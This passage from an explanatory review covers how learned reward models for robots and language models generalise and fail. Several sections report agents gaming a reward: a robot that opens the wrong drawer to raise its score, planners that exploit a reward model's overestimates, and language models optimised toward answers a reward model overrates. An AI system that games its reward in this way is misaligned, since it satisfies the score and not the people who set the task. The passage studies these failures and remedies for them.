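Several remedies had mixed results. Removing irrelevant measurements helped the reaching robot but not the feeding robot, where the misleading measurement was relevant to the task. A penalty for leaving the range of the labelled data made performance worse, because the agent found ways to exploit the penalty as well. The scratching robot improved greatly when Tien and colleagues gave the reward model a feature that indicated a successful scratch, but this requires a designer who knows which feature the model lacks.

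People could instead say why they prefer one run. Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026), in *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback*, added a short reason to each comparison, such as "the cube is larger". One network turns a run into a list of numbers φ, and a language model turns the reason into a list ψ of the same length. The method splits φ into a part that points in the direction of the reason and a remainder:

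$$\phi_{\parallel} = \frac{\phi\cdot\psi}{\lVert\psi\rVert^2}\,\psi, \qquad \phi_{\perp} = \phi - \phi_{\parallel}$$

The version that did best on the tests below is trained to explain the preference from the first part alone and to give both runs the same score from the remainder. Anything unrelated to the reason then has little influence on the comparison.

In the test tasks, the robot had to handle the larger of two cubes. Within each task, the larger cube always had the same colour during training, and the test swapped the cubes' colours. An ordinary reward model trained on camera images from two tasks judged 87% of comparisons in the picking task correctly before the swap but only 17% after it, far below chance, because it was following the colour. With reasons, accuracy after the swap was 71%. Training on four tasks raised accuracy after the swap to 53% without reasons and 96% with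 them. Some of the improvement therefore came from variety, since the larger cube was red in half of the tasks and blue in the other half.

In a version that used measurements instead of images, accuracy on the swapped picking task was 78% when only a quarter of the comparisons included a reason, and 82% when all of them did. But programs wrote all the labels and reasons, and all the tests were simulated. Real trainers may not know or state what decided their preference.

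### Search finds the model's mistakes

Even a model that uses the right features makes errors, and an agent that searches for high scores tends to find overestimates. Suppose 256 plans are equally good, and the model's errors on them are independent and normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. On average, the highest score will be 2.8 points too high. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) describes how optimising an imperfect reward usually improves the true result at first, then makes it worse. This can happen even when the reward model is accurate on its training data, because optimisation changes which states the agent visits.

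Bakshi and Bose (2026), in *Goodhart in the Planner*, measured the effect in simulated robots. At each step, their planner varies the actions of a policy copied from demonstrations to produce 256 short plans. A learned model scores the plans, and the planner carries out the first action of their weighted average. Gentle search weights the plans almost equally, while hard search puts nearly all the weight on the best-scoring ones. These are the results for opening a drawer:

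| How the robot chose its actions | Average true return | Drawer opened |
|---|---|---|
| Copied policy, no search | 898 | 10 of 10 |
| True reward, hard search | 1,090 | 10 of 10 |
| 500 labels from a program, gentle search | 707 | 18 of 20 |
| 500 labels from a program, hard search | 504 | 11 of 20 |
| 300 labels from a person, gentle search | 851 | 20 of 20 |
| 300 labels from a person, hard search | 216 | 0 of 20 |

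The model trained on the person's labels had the highest accuracy in the study on unseen comparisons, 97%, but it guided the planner worst. The person had called 55 of the 300 pairs too close to decide. In further tests, the planner opened the drawer in 6 of 10 runs with a model trained on all 300 pairs in their true order, but never with a model trained only on the pairs that the person could decide. The planner has to compare variations on a good plan, and most of those are too close for the person to decide.

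Search sometimes helps. In a window-opening task, it improved the true return with every number of labels that Bakshi and Bose tried. Accuracy on held-out labels did not show which models were safe. One drawer model predicted 88% of new comparisons correctly, but its scores for the planner's proposals had a correlation of only 0.07 with their true value.

Bakshi and Bose also proved how much a planner can rely on its scores. Let σ_e be the spread of the model's errors across the proposed plans. If the planner spreads its weight equally over the best k of N plans, then

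$$\text{true gain} \;\ge\; \text{estimated gain} - \sigma_e\sqrt{\frac{N}{k}-1}$$

Here the gain is relative to weighting all plans equally. For normally distributed scores with a spread of 1, picking the single best of 256 plans has an estimated gain of about 2.8, but errors can reduce this by up to 16σ_e, so an improvement is certain only if σ_e is below about 0.18. Averaging the best 64 plans has a smaller estimated gain of 1.27, but an improvement is certain for σ_e up to about 0.73. Once the errors vary as much as the scores, no choice of weights guarantees a gain, and the safest choice is to weight all plans equally, as a feedback table does when it has no labels.

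To apply this result, the planner needs an estimate of its model's errors. Disagreement within an ensemble understated them by a factor of up to 2.8, because models trained on the same labels share mistakes. The heads in *FRESH* could have the same weakness. Bakshi and Bose instead compared the model's ranking of 100 pairs of the planner's proposals with a ranking by true return, then set the search strength accordingly. In the drawer task and a plate-sliding task, every run succeeded with 86% to 94% of the copied policy's return, so the rule prevented failures but did not improve on running without search.

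A real robot would need a person to rank those 100 pairs. The person whose labels trained the model can't expose mistakes that it learned from those labels. When that person ranked the pairs, the drawer opened in only 5 of 10 runs. It opened in all 10 when a second person ranked them.

Optimisation can also make one kind of failure more common while the success rate rises. In *CriticHack*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained a simulated robot to open the middle of several drawers. The rewards came from a general-purpose model that scores camera images against an instruction. Success rose by 10.2 percentage points, but the share of runs in which the robot opened the wrong drawer rose by 10.9 points. Training on the simulator's own record of success raised success by 13.9 points and wrong-drawer failures by only 1.6. On a physical robot, training with the model's rewards raised wrong-drawer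 failures from 8% to 24% of trials.

This can happen even if the model scores successes higher than wrong-drawer failures. When a penalty keeps the new policy close to the old one, the ideal new policy multiplies the old probability of each outcome by exp(score/β), where β is the strength of the penalty, and rescales. Take scores of 0.6 for a success, 0.55 for the wrong drawer and 0.1 for other failures, with β = 0.5:

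| Outcome | Share before | Share after |
|---|---|---|
| Success | 17% | 31% |
| Wrong drawer | 14% | 23% |
| Other failure | 69% | 46% |

The first two outcomes become more common as the third becomes less common. Luo and colleagues used this reasoning to predict which of three arrangements in a block-stacking task would cause trouble. Training raised the rate of wrong-object stacks from 20% to 69% in the arrangement they had flagged, and did not raise it in the other two.

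Their remedy needs no labels. They re-rendered each run with every object the instruction did not mention back in its original place, then scored the new images. The robot could no longer raise its score by opening the wrong drawer, and those failures rose by only 1.9 points while success rose by 14.1. However, the method requires a simulator that can redraw the scene and an instruction that names the right object.

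### Different ratings for nearly identical behaviour

The methods so far assume that each trainer has a stable opinion to learn. Ji and Chen's *Pref-GUIDE* found conflicting ratings in the data from GUIDE's 50 trainers, which casts doubt on this assumption. The paper illustrated the conflicts with pairs of similar clips taken at least 100 steps apart in the same session.

If a clip is rated +0.8 early on and its near-copy is rated −0.6 later, a table would store the ratings under separate states, where they wouldn't conflict. A network that predicts ratings would average them to about 0.1 for both clips, which matches neither judgement. The ratings may differ because the person's standards changed, or because each clip contains only three consecutive images and leaves out information the person used. For example, searching a corner of a maze is sensible the first time and pointless the third,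 and only someone who had watched the whole run could tell which search a clip showed. Such gaps can be serious. Tien and colleagues found that a feeding robot's success rate fell to 4% when their reward model had no information about where the food was.

Ji and Chen's solution is to compare only ratings given close together. Suppose a rating is the sum of the behaviour's quality q and the trainer's current generosity b:

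$$f_i - f_j = (q_i - q_j) + (b_i - b_j)$$

If generosity barely changes within a few seconds, the second bracket is close to zero and the difference reflects quality alone. The method takes ten consecutive ratings, which cover five seconds, and turns them into 45 comparisons. Ratings that differ by less than 5% of the scale count as ties. Removing either the short window or the ties made the agents perform worse.

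A second version also combines the trainers. It fits a separate model to each person's comparisons, lets all 50 models vote on every pair of clips, and trains on the share of votes. The tests covered the period after the trainers had left, in Bowling and two maze games. For the 15 people with the best scores on cognitive tests, comparisons from a single trainer worked better than GUIDE's predicted ratings in all three games. With all 50 people, single-trainer comparisons did slightly worse than GUIDE in one maze game. Voting worked well with both groups and, in the maze games, beat an expert-designed reward.

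Voting needs many trainers, though, and would not correct a mistake that most of them share. Pooling everyone's comparisons in one model did better than voting in Bowling but worse in the mazes, where people's labels conflicted more.

### Asking for the labels that help most

If a feedback model is unreliable where it has few labels, the agent can ask for more there. Wout and colleagues had their agent request feedback more often when its feedback model was uncertain. On Cart Pole, with 10% of the corrections wrong, this agent learned faster than one that received equally frequent feedback at random times. In the diabetes simulation described earlier, asking about uncertain actions also worked better than asking at random. Both experiments used simulated trainers.

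Uncertainty estimates don't help when the model is confidently wrong, so another approach is to label what the agent does when it optimises the model. Bakshi and Bose used 250 of their 500 drawer labels on the original data, let the planner search with the resulting model, and applied the other 250 to what the planner then did. With hard search, the return rose from 504 to 834, and the drawer opened in 8 of 10 runs. When they also used an ensemble and subtracted its disagreement from the score, the return reached 975 and the drawer opened in all ten runs. This was about as good as using 2,000 labels on the original data, and better than the copied policy without search.

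This result conflicts with an earlier one. For 50 rounds, Tien and colleagues added comparisons involving ten runs of the newest policy, but the learned reward still led to poor behaviour. The tasks and training methods differ too much to say why the results conflict. New labels on bad behaviour can show that a particular trick is wrong, but the model may still learn to rely on another misleading feature.

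Even with selective labelling, some tasks use many labels. According to Bakshi and Bose, the planner in *UBP2* (2026) favours plans with uncertain scores to collect labels on them. Its budget ranges from 500 comparisons for closing a door to 10,000 for using a hammer.

Sometimes no question about the current environment can help. Larian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning*, proved that even unlimited feedback in one environment can leave the reward ambiguous. In their setting, the reward is a weighted sum of features with unknown weights w. If Φ⁺ and Φ⁻ are the feature totals of a preferred and a rejected run, the comparison tells the agent that

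$$w\cdot(\Phi^{+}-\Phi^{-}) \ge 0$$

Suppose every route through a building crosses exactly one wet floor. The wet-floor feature then cancels out whenever the trainer compares two routes, so the agent can't learn how much the trainer dislikes wet floors, however many questions it asks. In a second building with a dry route, one comparison could reveal that the trainer dislikes them. Cubes that are always large and red pose the same problem, which a scene with a large blue cube would solve.

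Larian and colleagues' algorithm first selects the environments that together reveal the most about the weights, then selects feedback within them. They tested it on small grid worlds and on mazes with lava, generating 50 layouts of each and holding out ten. With the selected feedback, agents performed as well as agents that knew the true reward in the unseen grid worlds, and almost as well in the unseen lava mazes. Agents given the same amount of randomly chosen feedback did clearly worse. The algorithm used 4 to 12 layouts on average, depending on the game and the type of feedback.

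The best type of feedback depended on how much of it the agent could get. With only five pieces, demonstrations narrowed down the weights most, because each one shows that a route is at least as good as every alternative from the same start. With unlimited feedback, comparisons were the most informative, because they can rank any two routes.

The algorithm assumes an expert teacher who already knows the true reward and how every training environment works. A person with only a rough idea of good behaviour could not calculate which layouts to use, but could still vary the scenes in which they give feedback.

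## Does the same problem arise when robots and language models learn from human preferences?

Both face the same problem. A language model almost never writes a text that someone has already judged, and a robot's camera almost never records the same image twice, so a feedback table would be useless for either. Developers instead train reward models, which are feedback models that score whole answers or stretches of behaviour. They usually start from networks already trained on huge amounts of text, images or video. Reward models give useful scores for inputs that nobody has judged, but their accuracy can drop sharply on inputs unlike the labelled ones.

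### Why a table of judged texts would stay empty

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Its state is the prompt plus the text so far, and its action is the next token. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are 50,000²⁰, or about 10⁹⁴, possible strings of just 20 tokens.

Most of those strings are nonsense, but there are still far too many sensible ones for a table. In Anthropic Helpful, a dataset in which people compared pairs of answers, the preferred answers average 56 tokens. Even if only three tokens were plausible at each position, a single prompt would have about 5 × 10²⁶ possible answers of that length, while the dataset has 115,396 training comparisons. A table could work for little beyond a fixed list of yes-or-no questions.

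### Learning a reward from comparisons

The method that language-model developers later adopted comes from work on games and simulated robots. In *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) showed people pairs of video clips, each one or two seconds long, and asked which showed better behaviour. They trained a neural network to assign a reward to each step so that the preferred clip had the higher total. Meanwhile, the agent used reinforcement learning to maximise this predicted reward, without access to the task's own reward.

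The network turns two totals, R₁ and R₂, into a probability with the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952 for ranking things by paired comparisons:

$$P(\text{clip 1 preferred}) = \frac{e^{R_1}}{e^{R_1}+e^{R_2}}$$

If the totals are 2 and 1, the person should prefer the first clip with probability 0.73. If they are 4 and 1, the probability is 0.95. Training adjusts the network's weights to make people's actual choices as probable as possible. Adding the same amount to both totals doesn't change the probability, so comparisons reveal only differences in reward.

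People also make mistakes when the better clip is obvious, so Christiano and colleagues assumed that 10% of answers were random. The predicted probability of 0.73 then becomes 0.9 × 0.73 + 0.05 = 0.71, and no prediction can exceed 0.95. Deep Policy Shaping makes the same correction for a trainer with a consistency of 0.95.

Storing comparisons in a table would make the original problem worse, because an entry would only help if the same two clips appeared together again. A million clips form about 500 billion pairs. The network avoids this by learning a reward for each step, and these rewards can be added up to score any clip.

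Agents trained on 700 human comparisons per task nearly matched ordinary reinforcement learning on most of eight simulated robot tasks. Results were more mixed on seven Atari games, which took 5,500 comparisons each. One simulated robot used 900 comparisons to learn backflips, for which no reward function existed, in less than an hour. People judged less than 1% of the agents' experience. However, each result with human labels came from a single run, and the researchers gave the feedback for the backflip and two of the eight robot tasks.

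When Christiano and colleagues collected all the comparisons at the start of training, the agents did poorly because they later reached states unlike the labelled ones. In Pong, some agents learned to avoid losing points but not to score, which led to endless rallies.

### From video clips to written answers

For a language model, people compare two answers to the same prompt instead of two clips. *When In-Distribution Gains Fail* (Le, Cao and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2020 project on summarising text and two 2022 projects on training general assistants as examples of this approach. The reward model takes a prompt x and an answer y and returns one number, r(x, y). It is trained with the same formula, but the scores of the two answers replace the clips' totals.

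Developers then use the scores in one of two ways. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, they adjust the language model so that its answers score higher. In best-of-N sampling, they leave the language model unchanged, generate several answers and keep the one with the highest score. Both methods apply the reward model to new answers that nobody has compared.

Some labels come from language models instead of people. UltraFeedback, another widely used dataset, contains preferences derived from GPT-4's judgements. A reward model trained on it predicts GPT-4's preferences, which may differ from people's.

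### What pretraining adds

Christiano and colleagues' reward networks had to learn from the comparisons which details of an image mattered. A reward model for text usually starts as a pretrained language model, which has learned to predict text without any human judgements. Deep TAMER's image encoder was an early, much smaller example of pretraining without human judgements.

The pretrained network turns a prompt and answer into a list of numbers, z(x, y). In the simplest design, the network stays fixed and the comparisons only determine a list of weights w:

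$$r(x,y) = w \cdot z(x,y)$$

For two texts with representations z₁ and z₂, the scores can then differ by at most

$$|r_1-r_2| \le \lVert w\rVert\,\lVert z_1-z_2\rVert$$

If pretraining has placed two paraphrases close together, a judgement of one carries over to the other, so a few thousand labels can affect scores for texts that nobody has read.

By the same inequality, if two answers have nearly identical representations, the reward model can't give them very different scores without large weights, which would also exaggerate other small differences. This is a problem if one answer recommends 20 milligrams of a drug and the other recommends 200. The similarity measure learned in pretraining may give little weight to a difference that matters to the trainer.

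*Rewarding DINO* (2026) tests a similar case in robotics. Its reward model uses fixed, pretrained encoders for images and for the goal description. The training data includes a robot opening a drawer, and the model then has to score a robot closing one. The images are much the same, but progress runs in the opposite direction, so the model has to use the goal description correctly. The paper calls this generalisation challenging with such a small dataset.

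The labels may also fit a simpler rule than the one people had in mind. In the three helpfulness datasets that Le and colleagues used, the longer answer is preferred in 56% to 59% of pairs, compared with only 34% to 43% in their three harmlessness datasets. A reward model that learned "longer is better" from the helpfulness data would do worse than chance on the harmlessness data. *RM-Distiller* (2026) reports that a standard Bradley–Terry reward model did badly on a test of such biases because it relied on superficial patterns.

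Labels that affect a model's scores far beyond the labeled examples can also spread a mistake. *Compression Precedes, Content Decides* (2026) describes reward models that learned from 1,000 comparisons in a single subject to score harmful answers above harmless ones. A model trained on medical advice scored the harmful answer higher in 86% of pairs from other subjects, and one trained on financial advice did so in 95%. The medical model chose the harmful answer in every pair about safety at home, but in only 55% of pairs about relationships.

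### How well do reward models judge unfamiliar text?

Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025), in *RewardBench 2*, tested more than 100 reward models on 1,865 prompts. About 70% of the prompts came from real conversations with chatbots and had not appeared in earlier tests. For most prompts, the model had to give its highest score to the one correct answer out of four, so guessing would succeed 25% of the time. The best model averaged 84.1%:

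| Skill | Score of the best model overall |
|---|---|
| Staying on topic | 98.4% |
| Safety | 96.7% |
| Factual accuracy | 84.6% |
| Treating equally correct answers alike | 81.2% |
| Mathematics | 77.6% |
| Following precise instructions, such as avoiding a letter | 66.3% |

On average, models scored about 20 points lower on RewardBench 2 than on the original RewardBench, which used pairs of answers. The drop reflects more than generalisation, because the new prompts were deliberately difficult and choosing from four answers is harder than choosing from two. If a model ranks the correct answer above each wrong one 90% of the time, and its errors are independent, it picks the correct answer out of four 0.9³ = 73% of the time.

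In a newer test, the best answer depends on what the user wants. In *RMGAP*, Zhou and Li (2026) had language models write four answers to the same question in different styles, then write a prompt to suit each one. For a question about armed robbery, one prompt asks for a precise legal definition and another for an explanation to teenagers at a safety workshop. A good reward model should change its ranking of the answers when the prompt changes.

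None of the 24 models they tested did this reliably. The best accuracy was 70% on pairs and 49% when choosing from four answers. Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B, which had scored 78% on RewardBench 2, also scored only 49% here. Its training may have taught it what most people like in an answer, which doesn't help when all four answers are good and only one suits the user.

RMGAP probably exaggerates the weakness somewhat. Language models wrote the prompts and answers and did most of the quality control, while people checked a random 20%, so some of the answers labeled wrong may be acceptable. Without a score for human judges, it is also hard to tell how far the models fall below a realistic maximum.

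Le and colleagues ran the most direct test of unfamiliar inputs. They trained a reward model on one dataset and tested it on others about the same broad quality. These are the results on helpfulness for an eight-billion-parameter Llama model trained on each dataset's original labels:

| Trained on | Tested on HelpSteer3 | Tested on Anthropic Helpful | Tested on UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer3 | 79.3% | 61.0% | 73.5% |
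| Anthropic Helpful | 67.8% | 72.6% | 71.5% |
| UltraFeedback | 71.3% | 64.7% | 77.3% |

The model trained on HelpSteer3 is 79% accurate on new examples from that dataset and 61% accurate on Anthropic Helpful, compared with 50% for guessing. A model trained on Anthropic Helpful reaches only 73% there, so about 12 of the 18 points lost come from training on a different dataset, and the rest from Anthropic Helpful being harder to predict. Across six datasets and two families of models, training on a different dataset lowered accuracy by 5.2 points on average.

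The model trained on Anthropic Helpful scored 12 points lower on HelpSteer3 than the model trained on HelpSteer3 itself, even though Anthropic Helpful has more than six times as many training comparisons. HelpSteer3's preferred answers average 389 tokens, about seven times as long as Anthropic Helpful's, and its prompts are also longer.

However, the datasets also differ in who labelled them and by what criteria. If two groups of judges disagree about what is helpful, a model that has learned one group's opinion perfectly will still be marked wrong where the other group disagrees. Le and colleagues acknowledge that their experiments can't distinguish the effect of such disagreement from a failure to generalise.

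Their attempt to reduce the loss suggests that pretraining is part of what makes reward models generalise. Fine-tuning on one dataset changes the pretrained representation, which may lose distinctions that matter for other datasets. They added a penalty for moving the representation away from its pretrained values, and used a smaller model to label the training data. With the penalty, the accuracy of a Llama model trained on HelpSteer3 rose from 54% to 61% on Anthropic Helpful and from 76% to 78% on HelpSteer3. But a Qwen model's accuracy on Anthropic Helpful fell from 59% to 57%, so keeping the pretrained representation doesn't always help.

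### Pretrained reward models for robots

A robot's reward model takes a video and an instruction such as "open the drawer" and estimates how well the robot has done. In *RoboReward*, Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues (2026) trained such models on 45,072 examples rated from 1 (no success) to 5 (perfect). They started with networks already trained on images and text.

Most existing robot recordings show successes, so Lee and colleagues created failures from them. They changed the instructions that went with the videos, for example by pairing a video of a robot putting a pepper in a pot with an instruction to put it on a shelf. They also cut videos off before the robot had finished. Without these artificial failures, the smaller model's average error rose from 0.85 to 1.45 rating points, although it barely changed on the one data source that already contained real failures. The model had learned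 to recognise failure on one type of robot, but this didn't carry over to others.

The test set contained 2,831 examples that people had checked, with task descriptions that did not appear in training. The larger RoboReward model had the lowest average error of 22 models, at 0.67 points. By comparison, always answering 3 would give an error of 1.2 if all five ratings were equally common. But the same model's error was 1.39 on one two-armed robot, so a model's ratings can still be nearly useless for a particular robot even when its average error is low.

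Lee and colleagues then used the larger model to train a real robot arm on two tasks in settings that were new to it. The table shows how often the robot succeeded in 20 attempts:

| Source of the reward | Moving a toy monkey onto a towel | Opening a drawer |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | 5% | 10% |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, a general robotics model | 10% | 45% |
| RoboReward | 50% | 80% |
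| A person | 75% | 90% |

The reward model therefore replaced much of the person's work, even though it had no labels for these settings. Each result comes from only 20 attempts, so how far the model still falls short of human rewards is uncertain.

*Robometer* (Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues, 2026) used far more data, with over a million recordings from 21 types of robot. Its model learns to estimate progress in each frame and to predict which of two recordings better completes the task. The comparisons need no new human labels, because the system can pair a success with a failure or play part of a success backwards.

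They tested it on 976 new recordings from three institutions. These covered six types of body, including human hands, and three of the six were absent from the training data. The measure was Kendall's rank correlation, which is 1 if the model ranks failed, partly successful and successful attempts perfectly, and 0 if its ranking is no better than chance:

| Version of the model | Rank correlation on new recordings |
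|---|---|
| Progress estimates only | 0.31 |
| Progress estimates and comparisons | 0.54 |
| The same, with failed attempts added | 0.64 |
| Same training, but a smaller network without the pretrained model | 0.01 |

If there are no ties, a correlation of 0.64 means the model orders 82% of pairs correctly. A million recordings were apparently almost useless without pretraining, although the network in the last row also differed in size and design. Comparisons and examples of failure also helped, so pretraining alone was not enough.

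*Demonstration-Free Success-Probability Reward Learning for Generalist Robot Policies* (September 2026) suggests that these models are less general than this. Wu, Wang and colleagues tested Robometer on LIBERO, a set of simulated tasks for a robot arm. The released model's rank correlation was only 0.03, but it rose to 0.85 after further training on 400 successful and 452 failed attempts from LIBERO. It is unclear why the released model did so poorly, since its training data already included LIBERO recordings. On MetaWorld, another set of simulated tasks, the correlation rose from 0.47 to 0.65 after further training.

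Wu and colleagues' own reward model learns from the results of the robot's attempts rather than from human preferences. At each step, it estimates the probability that the robot will eventually succeed, given what the camera has shown so far:

$$r_t = P(\text{success} \mid o_0,\dots,o_t)$$

At the end of an attempt, the training target is 1 for success and 0 for failure. At earlier steps, the target is the model's estimate at the next step, so information about the result gradually spreads back to earlier steps, as it does in Q-learning.

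With 1,600 attempts per benchmark, this model reached correlations of 0.98 on LIBERO and 0.94 on MetaWorld. It had trained on other attempts at the same tasks, so these results are weak evidence of how it would perform on unseen tasks. But they show that a modest amount of data from the right task can be more useful than a million recordings from elsewhere. On LIBERO's longest tasks, training with this model's rewards raised a robot policy's success rate by 10.8 percentage points, while training with Robometer's lowered it by 13.8.

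### Has pretraining removed the problem or moved it?

There is a case that reward models have removed most of the problem, because they can do a lot without a matching label. Every model in Le and colleagues' table beats chance on every dataset, and scores fall by only about five points on average when the dataset changes. RoboReward trained a real robot in settings where nobody had labelled anything. The benchmarks also concentrate on difficult cases, so everyday accuracy may be higher than the benchmark scores. If developers keep adding varied data, fewer inputs will be unfamiliar.

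However, a reward model gives unfamiliar inputs unreliable scores, whereas a table gives them none. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) defines the reward-model generalisation gap as the difference between how well a reward model predicts preferences on its training distribution and on the answers that the optimised language model produces. Performance on those answers matters more, because optimisation favours answers that the reward model overestimates. A test on held-out labels measures only performance on the training distribution, where a good average can still hide a group of prompts on which the reward model consistently fails.

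In a practical sign of this gap, Malik and colleagues found that reward models with high benchmark scores were not always the best for reinforcement learning. Results could be much worse when the reward model and the language model it was training came from different model families. Benchmark scores did predict results well in best-of-N sampling. This may be because best-of-N only selects among answers the language model already gives, while reinforcement learning changes the answers.

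The evidence favours the second case when an agent trains on the scores for a long time. Pretraining has solved the problem of missing entries, but scores far from the labels may still be wrong, and training can lead the agent there. Adding labels for the agent's latest behaviour helps, as it did in Christiano and colleagues' experiments. Wu and colleagues tried this with real robots, updating the reward model after each new round of attempts. Under unfamiliar conditions, the robots' final success rate was 15 to 20 percentage points higher than with a fixed reward model that had learned from the same attempts.
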